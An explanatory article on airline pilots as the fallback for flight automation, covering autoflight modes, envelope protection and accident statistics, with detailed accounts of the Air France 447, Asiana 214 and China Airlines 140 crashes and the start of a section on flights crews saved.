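# Airline pilots as the fallback for highly reliable flight automation

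## What the automation does and what the pilots are kept for

Automation flies an airliner for most of each flight while two pilots supervise. The *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report*, from Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, defines flight-deck automation as machines that perform functions pilots would otherwise perform. On a modern jet these machines hold height and speed, follow the planned route and, at suitable airports, land the aircraft. The pilots set them up, watch them, and take over when they fail, disconnect or meet a situation they cannot handle. This fallback role is one of the main reasons for having two pilots. Airliners no longer carry a navigator or flight engineer, but two pilots remain the legal minimum for large airliners in Europe, according to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency.

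### One flight from gate to runway

The autoflight system has three parts. The autopilot steers the aircraft by moving its control surfaces. The autothrottle sets engine thrust. The flight director only displays cues that show the pilots where to steer. The flight management system (FMS), a computer that holds the planned route, gives the autoflight system its targets, such as the next track, height and speed.

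A flight of about ninety minutes begins at the gate, where the pilots enter the route, the aircraft's weight and the forecast winds into the flight management system (FMS). They check each other's entries because the aircraft will follow the route as entered, even if it is mistyped. One pilot is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. The captain and first officer commonly swap these roles from flight to flight.

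The pilot flying steers the take-off by hand because the usual airliner autopilot cannot guide the aircraft down the runway, according to a pilot's column on the travel site Johnny Jet. The pilot monitoring calls out the speeds, and at the right speed the pilot flying raises the nose and follows the flight director into the climb. Pilots switch on the autopilot at widely different heights. In IATA's *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020), a survey of 5,650 pilots by the airlines' trade association, respondents generally gave 400 or 500 feet above the ground as the lowest permitted height for switching it on, but many kept flying by hand until the first level-off or until they had passed 10,000 feet.

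From then on the pilots work mostly through knobs and keys. When an air traffic controller asks for a new heading or altitude, the pilot flying dials it in and the autopilot turns or climbs the aircraft. In cruise the autoflight system follows the FMS route while the crew monitors fuel, weather and systems, talks to controllers, and considers where to go if something breaks. The FMS also calculates where the descent should begin. Controllers often disrupt that plan by shortening the route or keeping the aircraft high, and the pilots then have to work out how to lose the extra altitude and speed in the distance left.

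Near the airport the autopilot usually follows the instrument landing system, a pair of radio beams that mark the runway's centreline and the correct angle of descent. The pilots lower the flaps and the landing gear themselves. In good conditions most of IATA's respondents disconnect the autopilot around 1,000 feet and land by hand.

Pilots could often leave the autopilot on for the landing. Many airliners can land automatically, which John Cox, a retired captain quoted in Fortune (2017), said includes flying the approach, levelling off, touching down, tracking the centreline, braking and raising the spoilers. Pilots still control reverse thrust and turn the aircraft off the runway. Automatic landing requires a sufficiently precise radio beam, which many approaches lack, and controllers have to keep vehicles and other aircraft out of the areas where they would distort it. Manufacturers also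 set wind limits for automatic landing, so a pilot lands the aircraft in a gusty crosswind. The procedure is better suited to fog, when the air tends to be calm and pilots cannot see the runway in time to land by eye.

With so much automated, pilots do very little hand flying. In *Despite Consumer Worries, the Future of Aviation Will Be More Automated* (2019), Rice and Winter put the average at three to six minutes per flight on larger aircraft. Rough arithmetic supports this estimate. A jet on a normal approach descends about 700 feet a minute, so a pilot who disconnects the autopilot at 1,000 feet flies by hand for about a minute and a half before touchdown. The rest of the total depends on how soon the pilot engages the autopilot after take-off.

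### Modes

The autoflight system's mode is the rule it follows to control the aircraft. In one climb mode, the autothrottle sets climb power and the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold a chosen speed, so the rate of climb depends on how much power the engines can produce. In vertical-speed mode, the autopilot holds a chosen rate of climb and the autothrottle adjusts power to maintain speed. Both modes can take the aircraft to the same height, but if the pilot selects too high a rate in vertical-speed mode, the engines reach their limit and the aircraft slows down while the autopilot continues to hold that rate.

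Modes also change without anyone touching a control. As the aircraft nears its selected height, the automation switches from a climb mode to one that levels off. A pilot can arm the approach mode miles from the runway, but it becomes active only when the aircraft meets the radio beam. The crew cannot tell which mode is active just by remembering the last button pressed. The flight mode annunciator, a strip along the top of each pilot's main display, shows in short abbreviations what is controlling thrust, direction and height, and which modes are armed to come next. Many airlines have pilots read each change aloud. A crew that misses a change may believe the automation is still in the previous mode, an error called mode confusion.

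Pilots can also turn off only part of the automation. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US regulator's guidance to airlines, encourages practice in several combinations, such as flying with the autopilot off but the autothrottle and flight director on. Pilots call it "raw data" flying when they turn the flight director off as well and use only the basic instruments. This is much more demanding because the display no longer shows them what pitch and bank to fly.

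### Envelope protection and what happens when it goes

On fly-by-wire aircraft, which include every Airbus now in production and Boeing's 777 and 787, computers move the control surfaces on the wings and tail even when the autopilot is disconnected. The pilot's controls send electrical signals to the computers, which use rules called control laws to turn, for example, a pull on the stick into a movement of the tail surfaces.

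Airbus calls its usual set of flight-control rules normal law. Under normal law, the software keeps the aircraft within a safe range of speeds, angles and loads whatever the pilot does with the stick, which is known as envelope protection. If the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the software raises the nose only as far as is safe, so the aircraft doesn't stall. Boeing's version resists the pilot strongly, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can override it.

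These protections rely on small probes on the outside of the fuselage. To prevent a stall, the computers need measurements of how fast the air is moving past the aircraft and the angle at which it meets the wing. Several probes take each measurement so that the computers can reject a faulty reading that disagrees with the others. If too many probes fail, or the computers can't resolve a disagreement between them, the aircraft switches to a weaker control law. In Airbus's alternate law, some or all of the protections are gone and the aircraft can stall. In direct law, the control surfaces simply move in proportion to the stick.

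The same bad data often disconnects the autopilot. The crew may then have to take over without warning, with less protection than usual and with instruments they cannot fully trust, as happened on Air France 447 in 2009. Few pilots have much practice flying in that condition. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) covered a talk in which Sunjoo Advani, a training specialist, described asking a senior examiner to fly straight and level in direct law. The examiner "had a tough time doing it". This is an anecdote, though Advani said it was not a unique case.

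### What the two pilots answer for

Under FAA guidance, the pilot flying always controls the aircraft, even when the autopilot is on; the autopilot counts as a tool that pilot uses. The pilot monitoring checks the flight path, handles other tasks such as messages to the company, and must be ready to intervene. Both pilots must know where the aircraft is and where it should be going, and must be able to fly it there manually.

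The FAA goes further and expects pilots to be proficient enough to hand-fly at any moment, for an entire flight if necessary. In the same document, it acknowledges that pilots on average hand-fly for only a small part of their flying time, usually at take-off and landing, and that this may leave them less skilled than a sudden takeover requires. *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon*, a study of airline pilots, describes their main task today as monitoring the automatic systems and intervening when the automation fails.

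### How safe the combination is

Automation and pilots together have a very good safety record. IATA (2026) counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counted four in its July 2026 report. Airbus, in *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), and Boeing, in its *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), each counted three. The counts differ mostly because the reports differ in scope.

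| Source | Scope | Fatal accidents in 2025 | Per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IATA | Commercial jets and turboprops over 5,700 kg | 8 | 0.21 |
| ICAO | Scheduled flights, aeroplanes over 5,700 kg | 4 | 0.11 |
| Airbus | Mostly Western-built jets with over 40 seats, and cargo versions | 3 | 0.09 |
| Boeing | Jets over 27 tonnes, except those built in China or the former Soviet Union | 3 | 0.09 |

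Both manufacturers leave out Air India 171, the year's deadliest crash, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet settled its cause. Including it would raise Airbus's rate to 0.11. With numbers this small, a single year means little, but the longer trend is clearer. IATA's rate fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, and Boeing's fell by 60% between the last two decades.

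Three types of accident account for most fatal accidents in Airbus's figures for 2005 to 2025. Loss of control in flight, in which the crew fails to keep or regain control of an airborne aircraft, makes up 32%. Controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground or water, makes up 18%. Runway excursions, in which the aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway, make up another 18%. IATA recorded no loss-of-control accidents in 2025, for only the second time, but ICAO still ranks loss of control as the category that needs the most attention.

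Fatal accidents also cluster at the two ends of the flight. Boeing estimates that take-off, initial climb, final approach and landing take up about 6% of a ninety-minute flight, or some five minutes, yet 70% of the fatal accidents of 2016–2025 happened in these phases. Pilots largely fly these phases by hand, but the aircraft is also low and slow then, with the least room for human error or mechanical failure, so the overlap doesn't show that hand-flying causes the accidents.

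The falling accident rate should not be credited to automation alone. The best evidence for automation comes from Airbus, which sells fly-by-wire jets. Over the last ten years, such jets had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.14 for the previous generation, and their rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower. The gap is large and the mechanism is plausible, but the older jets differ from the newer ones in more than their software. The three older jets that had fatal accidents in 2025 were 20, 32 and 34 years old, and two were freighters. Envelope protection is not designed to prevent what happened to them: one collided with an army helicopter, one lost an engine from its wing, and one veered off a runway into a ground vehicle.

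Accident rates also depend heavily on where an airline flies and who supervises it. IATA's five-year accident rate for jets, fatal and non-fatal together, is 5.37 per million flights for African airlines and 0.14 for North Asian ones. Differences between the two regions' fleets are hardly enough to explain a factor of nearly forty. Some of the greatest safety gains came from machines and pilots acting together. The fatal accident rate for controlled flight into terrain fell by 94% in twenty years as terrain warning systems spread, but the typical system only sounds an alarm, and a pilot has to pull up. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture alongside technology, though the trend alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

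### The case for pilots in its simplest form

The instrumental case for keeping pilots is that fewer people die with them than would die without them. On this view, human control has no value for its own sake, so the same reasoning would justify removing pilots if fewer people died without them.

An obvious objection to keeping pilots as a fallback is that they should become less valuable as automation improves, and at some point do more harm than good. The argument is that a fallback's value is proportional to how often it is needed, and better automation needs pilots to intervene less often, while they still make mistakes of their own.

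A little algebra shows what the dispute turns on. Leave aside the routine jobs, such as take-off, that a future machine would have to learn. Let *f* be the number of flights per million on which the automation fails, or meets something beyond it, and people would die if no pilot stepped in. Let *s* be the share of those flights that the crew saves, and *e* the number per million that a crew crashes although the automation alone would have landed safely. Then

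fatal accidents per million flights = *f*(1 − *s*) + *e*

and pilots save lives on balance only if *fs* is greater than *e*, counting every fatal accident alike.

Accident statistics give the total but not *f*, *s* or *e*, and very different values can produce the same total. For example, two sets of invented numbers both give 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights, which is close to IATA's figure. If *f* is 100, *s* is 99.9% and *e* is 0.1, crews prevent almost 100 fatal accidents per million flights and cause 0.1, so pilots are worth having. If *f* is 0.1, *s* is 50% and *e* is 0.15, crews prevent 0.05 and cause 0.15, so flights would be safer without them.

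*f* also depends on the aircraft's surroundings, not only on the quality of the machine. Reports of false satellite-navigation signals, which can mislead an aircraft about its own position, rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025 in IATA's data. The surroundings had become more hostile, though no component had become less reliable. *s* may also fall as automation improves, if pilots who seldom need to step in become worse at it. How often do crews save flights that the automation would have lost, how often do they lose flights that it would have landed safely, and which number is shrinking faster?

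## Accidents in which crews were surprised or confused by the automation

Accident investigations give the most detailed view of pilots taking over from automation, or failing to, because flight recorders capture the aircraft's movements, the pilots' control inputs and the sound in the cockpit second by second. Three crashes are most relevant to pilots as a fallback. On Air France 447, the automation disconnected after a brief sensor fault, and the crew stalled an aircraft that could still fly. On Asiana 214 and China Airlines 140, no equipment had failed, but the crews misjudged what the automation was doing.

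### Air France 447

The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew, including three pilots. Search teams recovered its recorders from the Atlantic floor 23 months later, and the BEA, France's accident investigator, published its final report in July 2012.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet through a belt of tropical storms. The pilot flying, a 32-year-old co-pilot with 807 hours on the type, was uneasy about the weather and wanted to climb above the cloud, but the air was too warm to climb that high. At about 2:00 universal time the captain left to rest, as is normal on long flights. A second co-pilot, with 4,479 hours on the type, took the captain's seat as pilot monitoring. The captain had implied that the less experienced co-pilot would be in charge, but he never said so in front of both of them, and he left no instructions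 for crossing the storms.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, then the autothrottle did too. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed, and the measured speeds no longer agreed. The flight-control computers switched from normal law to a form of alternate law that does not protect against a stall.

The pilot flying said, "I have the controls." The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he moved his stick to the left and back, inputs the BEA called abrupt and excessive. Within about ten seconds he had raised the nose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The stall warning, a synthetic voice calling "stall" and a chirping sound, came on briefly. The speed shown on the left-hand display had fallen from about 275 knots to 60. At 2:10:16 the pilot monitoring said, "We've lost the speeds."

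He then noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to go down. The pilot flying pushed forward, which slowed the climb but did not stop it. By 2:10:36 the left-hand speed display was working again and showed 223 knots, about 50 fewer than before the climb. The aircraft was near 37,000 feet.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning came on again and sounded for 54 seconds. By then, the pilot flying could bring the aircraft back within its limits only by pushing the stick forward. Instead, the pilot set full thrust, as pilots do when they abandon a landing, and pulled the stick back. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, then began to fall with its nose still up.

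When the captain came back, at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was passing 35,000 feet and falling 10,000 feet a minute. The engines were close to full power. The nose was no more than 15 degrees above the horizon, but because the aircraft was falling so steeply, the air was meeting the wings at more than 40 degrees. This angle of attack determines whether a wing stalls, and the A330's cockpit did not display it. The co-pilots told the captain that they had lost control and tried everything.

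The stall warning stopped at about the moment the captain walked in, although the stall was getting worse. By design, the computers reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed is below 60 knots, and without those readings there is no warning. When the pilot flying later pushed the nose down, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. On at least two such occasions he then pulled back, which was the wrong response but silenced the warning.

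At about 10,000 feet both co-pilots were moving their sticks at the same time. None of the pilots said at any point that the aircraft was stalling. The recordings end at 2:14:28, a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, with the aircraft falling at 10,912 feet a minute and its nose 16 degrees up. All 228 people on board died.

### Why a minute without reliable speeds was fatal

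In the original fault, the left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 seconds and the right-hand display for at most 61 seconds. The right-hand display was wrong for longer partly because the pilot monitoring switched it to another data source just as its own was about to recover. By the time the displays were correct again, the aircraft was leaving the range in which it could fly.

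The BEA attributed much of the first reaction to the "startle effect", a term it used loosely for both startle and surprise. Psychologists distinguish the two. Startle is an involuntary jolt at something sudden, such as an alarm, and it passes quickly. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what happens, and it can last until they find an explanation that fits. The difference matters on this flight because a jolt can explain the first pull on the stick but can hardly explain pulling for most of the next four minutes. The BEA itself said the persistence was much harder to understand than the first movement. Its possible explanations included mental overload from trying to make sense of the failure, attention fixed on the rolling, and a half-conscious return to the climb the pilot had wanted earlier.

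High altitude left little room for the mistake. In cruise, the normal angle of attack is already close to the one that sets off the stall warning. The engines were also producing less thrust than level flight required, because the crew had chosen a slightly lower speed shortly before the failure and the thrust had then frozen at the reduced setting. The aircraft could therefore climb steeply only by losing speed. In alternate law, the A330's stick did not provide the cue a pilot gets on a conventional aircraft, where having to pull harder as the speed drops makes the approaching stall noticeable.

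The displays did not help the pilots find the cause. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but they displayed no message saying so. The system-fault screen instead listed consequences, such as the lost autothrottle and the weaker control law. One line gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the long stall warning. The flight director, whose cues had vanished with the speed data, came back in a different mode and showed a target climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The pilot flying may have followed it. Its cues to climb conflicted with the stall warning, and the BEA thought they probably made the warning less believable.

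Both co-pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier. The exercise included none of the many fault messages they saw over the Atlantic, and neither pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or hand-flying at high altitude. Their stall practice was at around 10,000 feet, and they knew the warning was coming. They had learned to respond to a stall warning at take-off with full thrust and a nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees. The BEA thought the pilot flying might have remembered that angle and applied it at 38,000 feet, where it could not work.

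These explanations are more convincing because other crews had also made mistakes. In the earlier cases of lost speed readings in cruise that the BEA studied, no crew had carried out the emergency manoeuvre, and almost every crew that heard the stall warning had dismissed it as irrelevant. Yet none of the known cases had involved a large departure from the flight path. Those crews apparently got through by keeping the aircraft roughly level until the readings returned, whereas Air France 447 climbed.

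Those uneventful outcomes had reassured Airbus, Air France and the regulators. They knew ice could block the probes but assumed the written procedure dealt with the risk. The BEA found that nobody had noticed how consistently crews failed to use the procedure. Air France had already begun fitting a newer type of probe, and modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before the flight left Rio.

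The BEA concluded more broadly that safety planning relied on pilots to steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault, then select the right procedure. If surprise keeps them from steadying the aircraft, they never reach the other two steps. Certification rules had graded the loss of airspeed readings as "major", a middle grade well below catastrophic, based on assumptions about crew behaviour that proved wrong on this flight. After the crash, EASA's test pilots tried blocked probes in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the grade. But they knew which failure was coming, unlike an airline crew at night, so their result is better evidence of how the aircraft handles than of how people react.

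### The recommendations and the court case

Many of the BEA's recommendations aimed to make pilots a better fallback. It asked EASA to require regular practice in hand-flying near a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude, and in hand-flying under each of the weaker control laws. It also wanted instructors to genuinely surprise pilots in simulator sessions. Regulators later issued rules and guidance to address the wider concern about hand-flying.

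The BEA also asked regulators to consider an angle-of-attack display and a specific warning for the condition that the computers had detected but not reported. It sought a visual stall warning and a review of the logic that silenced the audible one at very low speeds. It wanted the flight director's cues to disappear or give correct guidance during a stall warning. Finally, it called for compulsory study of how crews behave in incidents that end safely, so that regulators would not again assume that a procedure worked because the outcome was good.

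French prosecutors and courts took far longer to address criminal responsibility. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but Air France and Airbus later stood trial, and a lower court acquitted both in April 2023. The court accepted that the companies had made errors of "imprudence" but found no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

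The Paris Court of Appeal reversed that verdict on 21 May 2026 and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", as AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reported, and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by acting sooner on the icing of the probes and on pilot training, according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*. Both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, so the conviction is not final. Airbus said in its statement *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions and the earlier decisions.

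The appeal court's judgment does not overturn the BEA's findings, because the court ruled on legal fault and the BEA expressly assigned no blame. The BEA listed the pilots' inputs among the events that produced the crash, and the court found that the pilots' mistakes did not lessen the companies' share of the fault.

### Asiana 214 and speed control that had stopped

On Air France 447, a loud alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected. Mode confusion can occur without such an alarm, because the automation stays on.

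Asiana 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, approached San Francisco in clear weather on 6 July 2013. The instrument landing system's descent beam was out of service that summer, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye and from other instruments. The aircraft was too high, and to descend, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. That altitude was 3,000 feet, in case the crew abandoned the landing. The aircraft was already below it, so the automation added power and began a climb.

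The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. On the 777, doing this in flight level change mode puts the autothrottle into hold mode, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot put them and no longer maintains speed. The autothrottle was still switched on, and the pilot expected it to add power when the aircraft slowed to the target speed, as it would have in other modes.

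As the aircraft descended fast through the correct path, the approach briefly looked normal from the usual visual cues. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit safety organisation, called these indications deceptive because the engines were at idle and the speed was dropping rapidly. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013*, one of the pilots called for a go-around, an abandoned landing, only 1.5 seconds before impact. The aircraft hit the seawall in front of the runway at 106 knots, well below its target speed of 137. Three of the 307 people on board died.

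The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes an unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) reported, less exactly, that the pilots had inadvertently shut off the autothrottle. The Board's wording explains the accident better, because a pilot who sees that the autothrottle is on and believes it always controls speed has less reason to monitor airspeed than one who knows it is off.

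Any of the pilots could have saved the flight by reading the airspeed and pushing the thrust levers forward, even without understanding the hold mode. The NTSB accordingly listed the crew's handling of the descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and late go-around among the probable causes. Among the contributing factors, it listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot and the way Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described them.

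### China Airlines 140 and the autopilot that kept trimming

On 26 April 1994 the first officer of China Airlines 140, an Airbus A300-600R, was hand-flying an approach to Nagoya in Japan. He accidentally triggered the go lever, a control near his hand on the thrust levers that starts a go-around. The thrust rose, the flight director changed to go-around mode, and the aircraft drifted above its approach path. The crew wanted to land, but they engaged the autopilots without leaving go-around mode, so the autopilots commanded a climb.

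The captain told the first officer to push the nose down, and he pushed against strong resistance from the control wheel. This moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot responded by tilting the whole tailplane the other way until it reached its full nose-up position. For a while the two effects roughly cancelled out, but the aircraft was now badly out of balance. The crew did not know this because no alarm warned them that the tailplane was working against the elevators.

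As the aircraft slowed, another protective function added full thrust to prevent a stall. The A300's engines hang below its wings, so the extra thrust pushed the nose up further. The captain took the controls, judged that he could not land, and decided to go around after all. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board, according to Aviation Safety Network.

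Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve factors in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996). Several concerned the crew, who did not understand the mode change and coordinated poorly. Others were that the go lever was easy to trigger by accident, the manual described the automation unclearly, and pushing on the wheel in go-around mode did not disconnect the autopilot. Airbus had already designed a modification that would disconnect the autopilot under enough force on the wheel above 400 feet. But it had classed the change as recommended, not mandatory, and China Airlines had not installed it on this aircraft. The airline finished modifying its fleet within five months of the crash.

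A pilot who pushes hard on the controls expects to take over from the autopilot, but the A300's autopilot treated the push as a disturbance and moved the tailplane to counteract it. Two Boeing 737 MAX crews later also struggled against a moving tailplane, though in those cases faulty sensor data and different software caused the movement.

### Why pilots lose track of the mode

The Nagoya accident prompted the FAA to examine the whole generation of automated airliners, from the Boeing 737 to the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. Its team included European regulators and took advice from university researchers. In *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), the team reported that every manufacturer's aircraft had the same weaknesses, to varying degrees. It also heard concerns about mode awareness for every type it studied. Pilots repeatedly described automation surprises,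 in which the aircraft did something they had not expected, and summed them up in questions such as "What is it doing now?"

The mode display was part of the problem. Some codes stayed visible for only a few seconds, and the large moving pictures of speed, height and attitude on the same screen attracted more attention. A new code might flash or appear in a box, but pilots could easily miss it if they were looking elsewhere, as they often were with the autopilot on. The same code could also stand for different behaviour in different situations. On some aircraft, a button on the control panel stayed lit to show that the pilot had selected a mode, whether or not that mode was engaged. A pilot who checked the button instead of the mode display could wrongly conclude that the mode was engaged.

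Pilots were even more likely to miss a change they had not made themselves. The FAA's team called these indirect mode changes, which can result from earlier programming or from the aircraft crossing a limit. On some Boeing aircraft, exceeding a speed tolerance during a programmed descent switched the automation from holding the planned path to holding speed. The display changed by only a few letters, from "VNAV PTH" to "VNAV SPD", but the aircraft would probably miss the next height it was supposed to reach. In September 1994 a Tarom Airbus A310 stalled near Paris after slightly exceeding the speed limit for its flaps, which had triggered an indirect mode change. Nearly twenty years later, the autothrottle on Asiana 214 also changed mode indirectly when the pilot moved the thrust levers.

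The automation also had too many modes, and they were not standardized enough. A Boeing 747-400 crew could choose among five modes just for descent. Manufacturers used different names for modes that did much the same thing, and similar names or symbols for modes that behaved differently. Even aircraft from the same manufacturer could follow different paths between the same two altitudes. A pilot who changed aircraft types might respond to the new one in a way that was correct only for the old one. No airline that answered the team's questions used every mode, but manufacturers could not easily remove any because each was there at least partly because some airline had wanted it. Training was often inadequate too, and some airlines taught little or nothing about the climb and descent modes, which pilots found hardest, leaving crews to learn them on passenger flights.

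Pilots also had few good habits for checking modes. In older cockpits they had learned a fixed pattern for scanning the dials, but nobody had devised an equivalent for mode codes. Some airlines thought calling out every mode change was a distraction, and the FAA's team saw call-outs as a workaround for poor design when they were the main defence. The team noted that pilots usually discovered unexpected automation behaviour from the aircraft's movements, not from the mode display. They therefore found out late, and on Asiana 214 the movement that revealed the mode was a loss of speed close to the ground.

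The team worked from accident and incident reports, research and interviews, so it could explain how pilots lose track of modes but not how often each cause is responsible. Later reviews tried to measure those frequencies across many accidents. The team's diagnosis is most persuasive where accidents after 1996 show the same problems, as Asiana 214 did on an aircraft type the team had examined.

### Pilots, design or the handover

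The simplest reading is that the pilots failed. Each aircraft could still fly, and basic skills would have saved it: lowering the nose in a stall, watching the airspeed on approach, disconnecting an autopilot that is pulling the wrong way. The BEA noted that pilots learn the principles of stall recovery in their first few hours of training. *The Final Chapter*, an account of the BEA report in the aviation magazine *Flying*, concluded that almost everything in the chain of events concerned crew training and expectations. Crews that lost their speed readings before Air France 447 also had poor displays and little relevant training, but they did not stall.

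This reading is right about what would have prevented the crashes, but it doesn't explain why trained pilots failed to do it. The FAA's team warned in 1996 that it was too easy to write down "pilot error" and stop there. Replacing the crew will not make a stall warning effective if almost every crew dismisses it.

A second interpretation is that the design was at fault. The case for this is strongest at Nagoya, where a modification already existed that would have let the first officer's push disconnect the autopilot. The Japanese commission argued more generally that designers should plan for how crews really behave in an emergency, because people think less well under severe stress and routine training can only partly prepare them for it. The French appeal court went furthest in blaming the companies, although its judgment covered training as well as equipment. Still, many crews had flown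 all three types safely with the same designs, and neither Airbus nor Boeing could have foreseen every unusual combination of inputs. FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines* summarized the Nagoya findings as blaming both companies.

The third reading, that the handover between pilots and automation failed, fits the details best. On Air France 447 the crew suddenly got control back, without being told why and in a control law they hardly knew. On Asiana 214 the pilots did not notice that maintaining airspeed had become their job. On China Airlines 140 the first officer tried to take over by forcing the controls, but the autopilot stayed on. In each case, neither the pilots' behaviour nor the automation's is dangerous by itself. An autothrottle that does not move the thrust levers is harmless if the pilots know it will not, and an autopilot that trims for a climb is harmless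 if the crew wants to climb.

Almost any accident involving both a pilot and an autopilot can be called a failed handover, so the idea is useful only if it points to different remedies. Here it does. An autopilot that disconnects when the pilot pushes hard on the controls makes taking over easier without making the autopilot more reliable or the pilot more skilled. A message saying that the speed readings disagree would do the same. This complicates the case for keeping pilots, because their value as a fallback depends partly on how the automation stops, and even a system that fails once in a million flights can fail in a way that its crew cannot understand.

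### Limits of accident reports as evidence

Investigators study these flights because people died. If crews rescue 99 of every 100 flights on which the automation fails, the accident files will contain only the one they lost, and a reader will see pilots fail every time. Air France 447 is unusual because the BEA also looked at flights with the same fault that ended safely, and found that ignoring the procedure was normal but the steep climb was not. Most accident reports make a much more limited comparison or none.

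The same problem affects the figure in the FAA's 1996 report that investigators cited crew error as a major factor in two-thirds to three-quarters of all accidents. The figure leaves out the accidents that crews prevented, so it does not show that removing the crew would prevent most accidents. The FAA team wrote that human expertise or system design usually stops such situations from getting worse. It raised a similar objection to a 1993 Boeing study, which had found that following procedures could have prevented more accidents than any other single measure. The study had not counted the accidents that pilots avoided by departing from procedures.

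Hindsight distorts the reports in another way. An investigator knows that Air France 447 was stalling and can pick out the stall warning from the other alerts. The crew received it along with an altitude alert and a series of fault messages, after two brief warnings that had seemed to mean nothing. The vital information looks obvious afterwards, but as the FAA's team pointed out, it clearly was not obvious to the people who made the error.

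Flight recorders capture what pilots did and said better than what they saw or thought. Air France 447's recorder did not store the speed shown to the pilot flying or the position of the flight director's cues. The BEA had to reconstruct both, and it could give only possible reasons why he kept pulling back on the stick. Careful investigators acknowledge this uncertainty, as the BEA did, but short retellings tend to present possible explanations as fact.

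The accidents are also hard to divide into those caused by the automation and those caused by the crew. Air France 447 comes closest to an automation failure from which the crew did not recover. Yet small corrections for about a minute would probably have been enough, although somebody would have had to act eventually because the thrust was frozen too low. At Nagoya, the autopilot would probably have climbed away safely if left alone, so the crew turned a harmless mistake into a fatal one, but their pushing was so dangerous only because of the autopilot's trimming. For Asiana 214, it makes little sense to compare the crew with the automation alone, because the runway's descent beam was out of service and no automatic landing was available.

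Incidents that end safely leave far less evidence than accidents. The BEA found that crews often reported incidents too vaguely to show how serious they had been, and that investigators frequently had neither prompt testimony nor a cockpit voice recording. Before Air France 447, other crews had lost their airspeed readings and landed safely. Their flights repeatedly showed that the official procedure was not what saved them, but nobody put the cases together before the accident.

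## Flights that crews saved and flights that crews endangered

A few flights that crews rescued have received investigations as thorough as those of crashes, usually because people were hurt or the aircraft suffered heavy damage. They cannot show how often crews save an aircraft, but they do show what a rescue involves. Three rescues and three crashes give the range:

| Flight | What went wrong first | What the pilots did | Deaths |
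|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 (2008) | A data unit sent false readings to the flight-control computers | Flew by hand and diverted | 0 of 315 |
| US Airways 1549 (2009) | Birds disabled both engines | Glided onto the Hudson River | 0 of 155 |
| Qantas 32 (2010) | An engine burst and damaged the wing | Worked out what still functioned, then landed | 0 of 469 |
| Lion Air 610 (2018) | A false sensor reading made software push the nose down | Fought the software without switching it off | 189 of 189 |
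| Ethiopian 302 (2019) | The same | Switched it off, then could not regain control | 157 of 157 |
| Germanwings 9525 (2015) | The co-pilot decided to crash | Set the autopilot to descend into the Alps | 150 of 150 |

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending false values. These units supply the aircraft's other systems with speed, height, attitude and angle of attack. The autopilot disconnected within seconds, and the captain began flying by hand. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded together, although they were unlikely to both be correct.

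Two minutes later, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the flight-control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down. The command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reported, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The captain pulled back on the stick, at first without effect, and the aircraft lost 650 feet before it recovered. A milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

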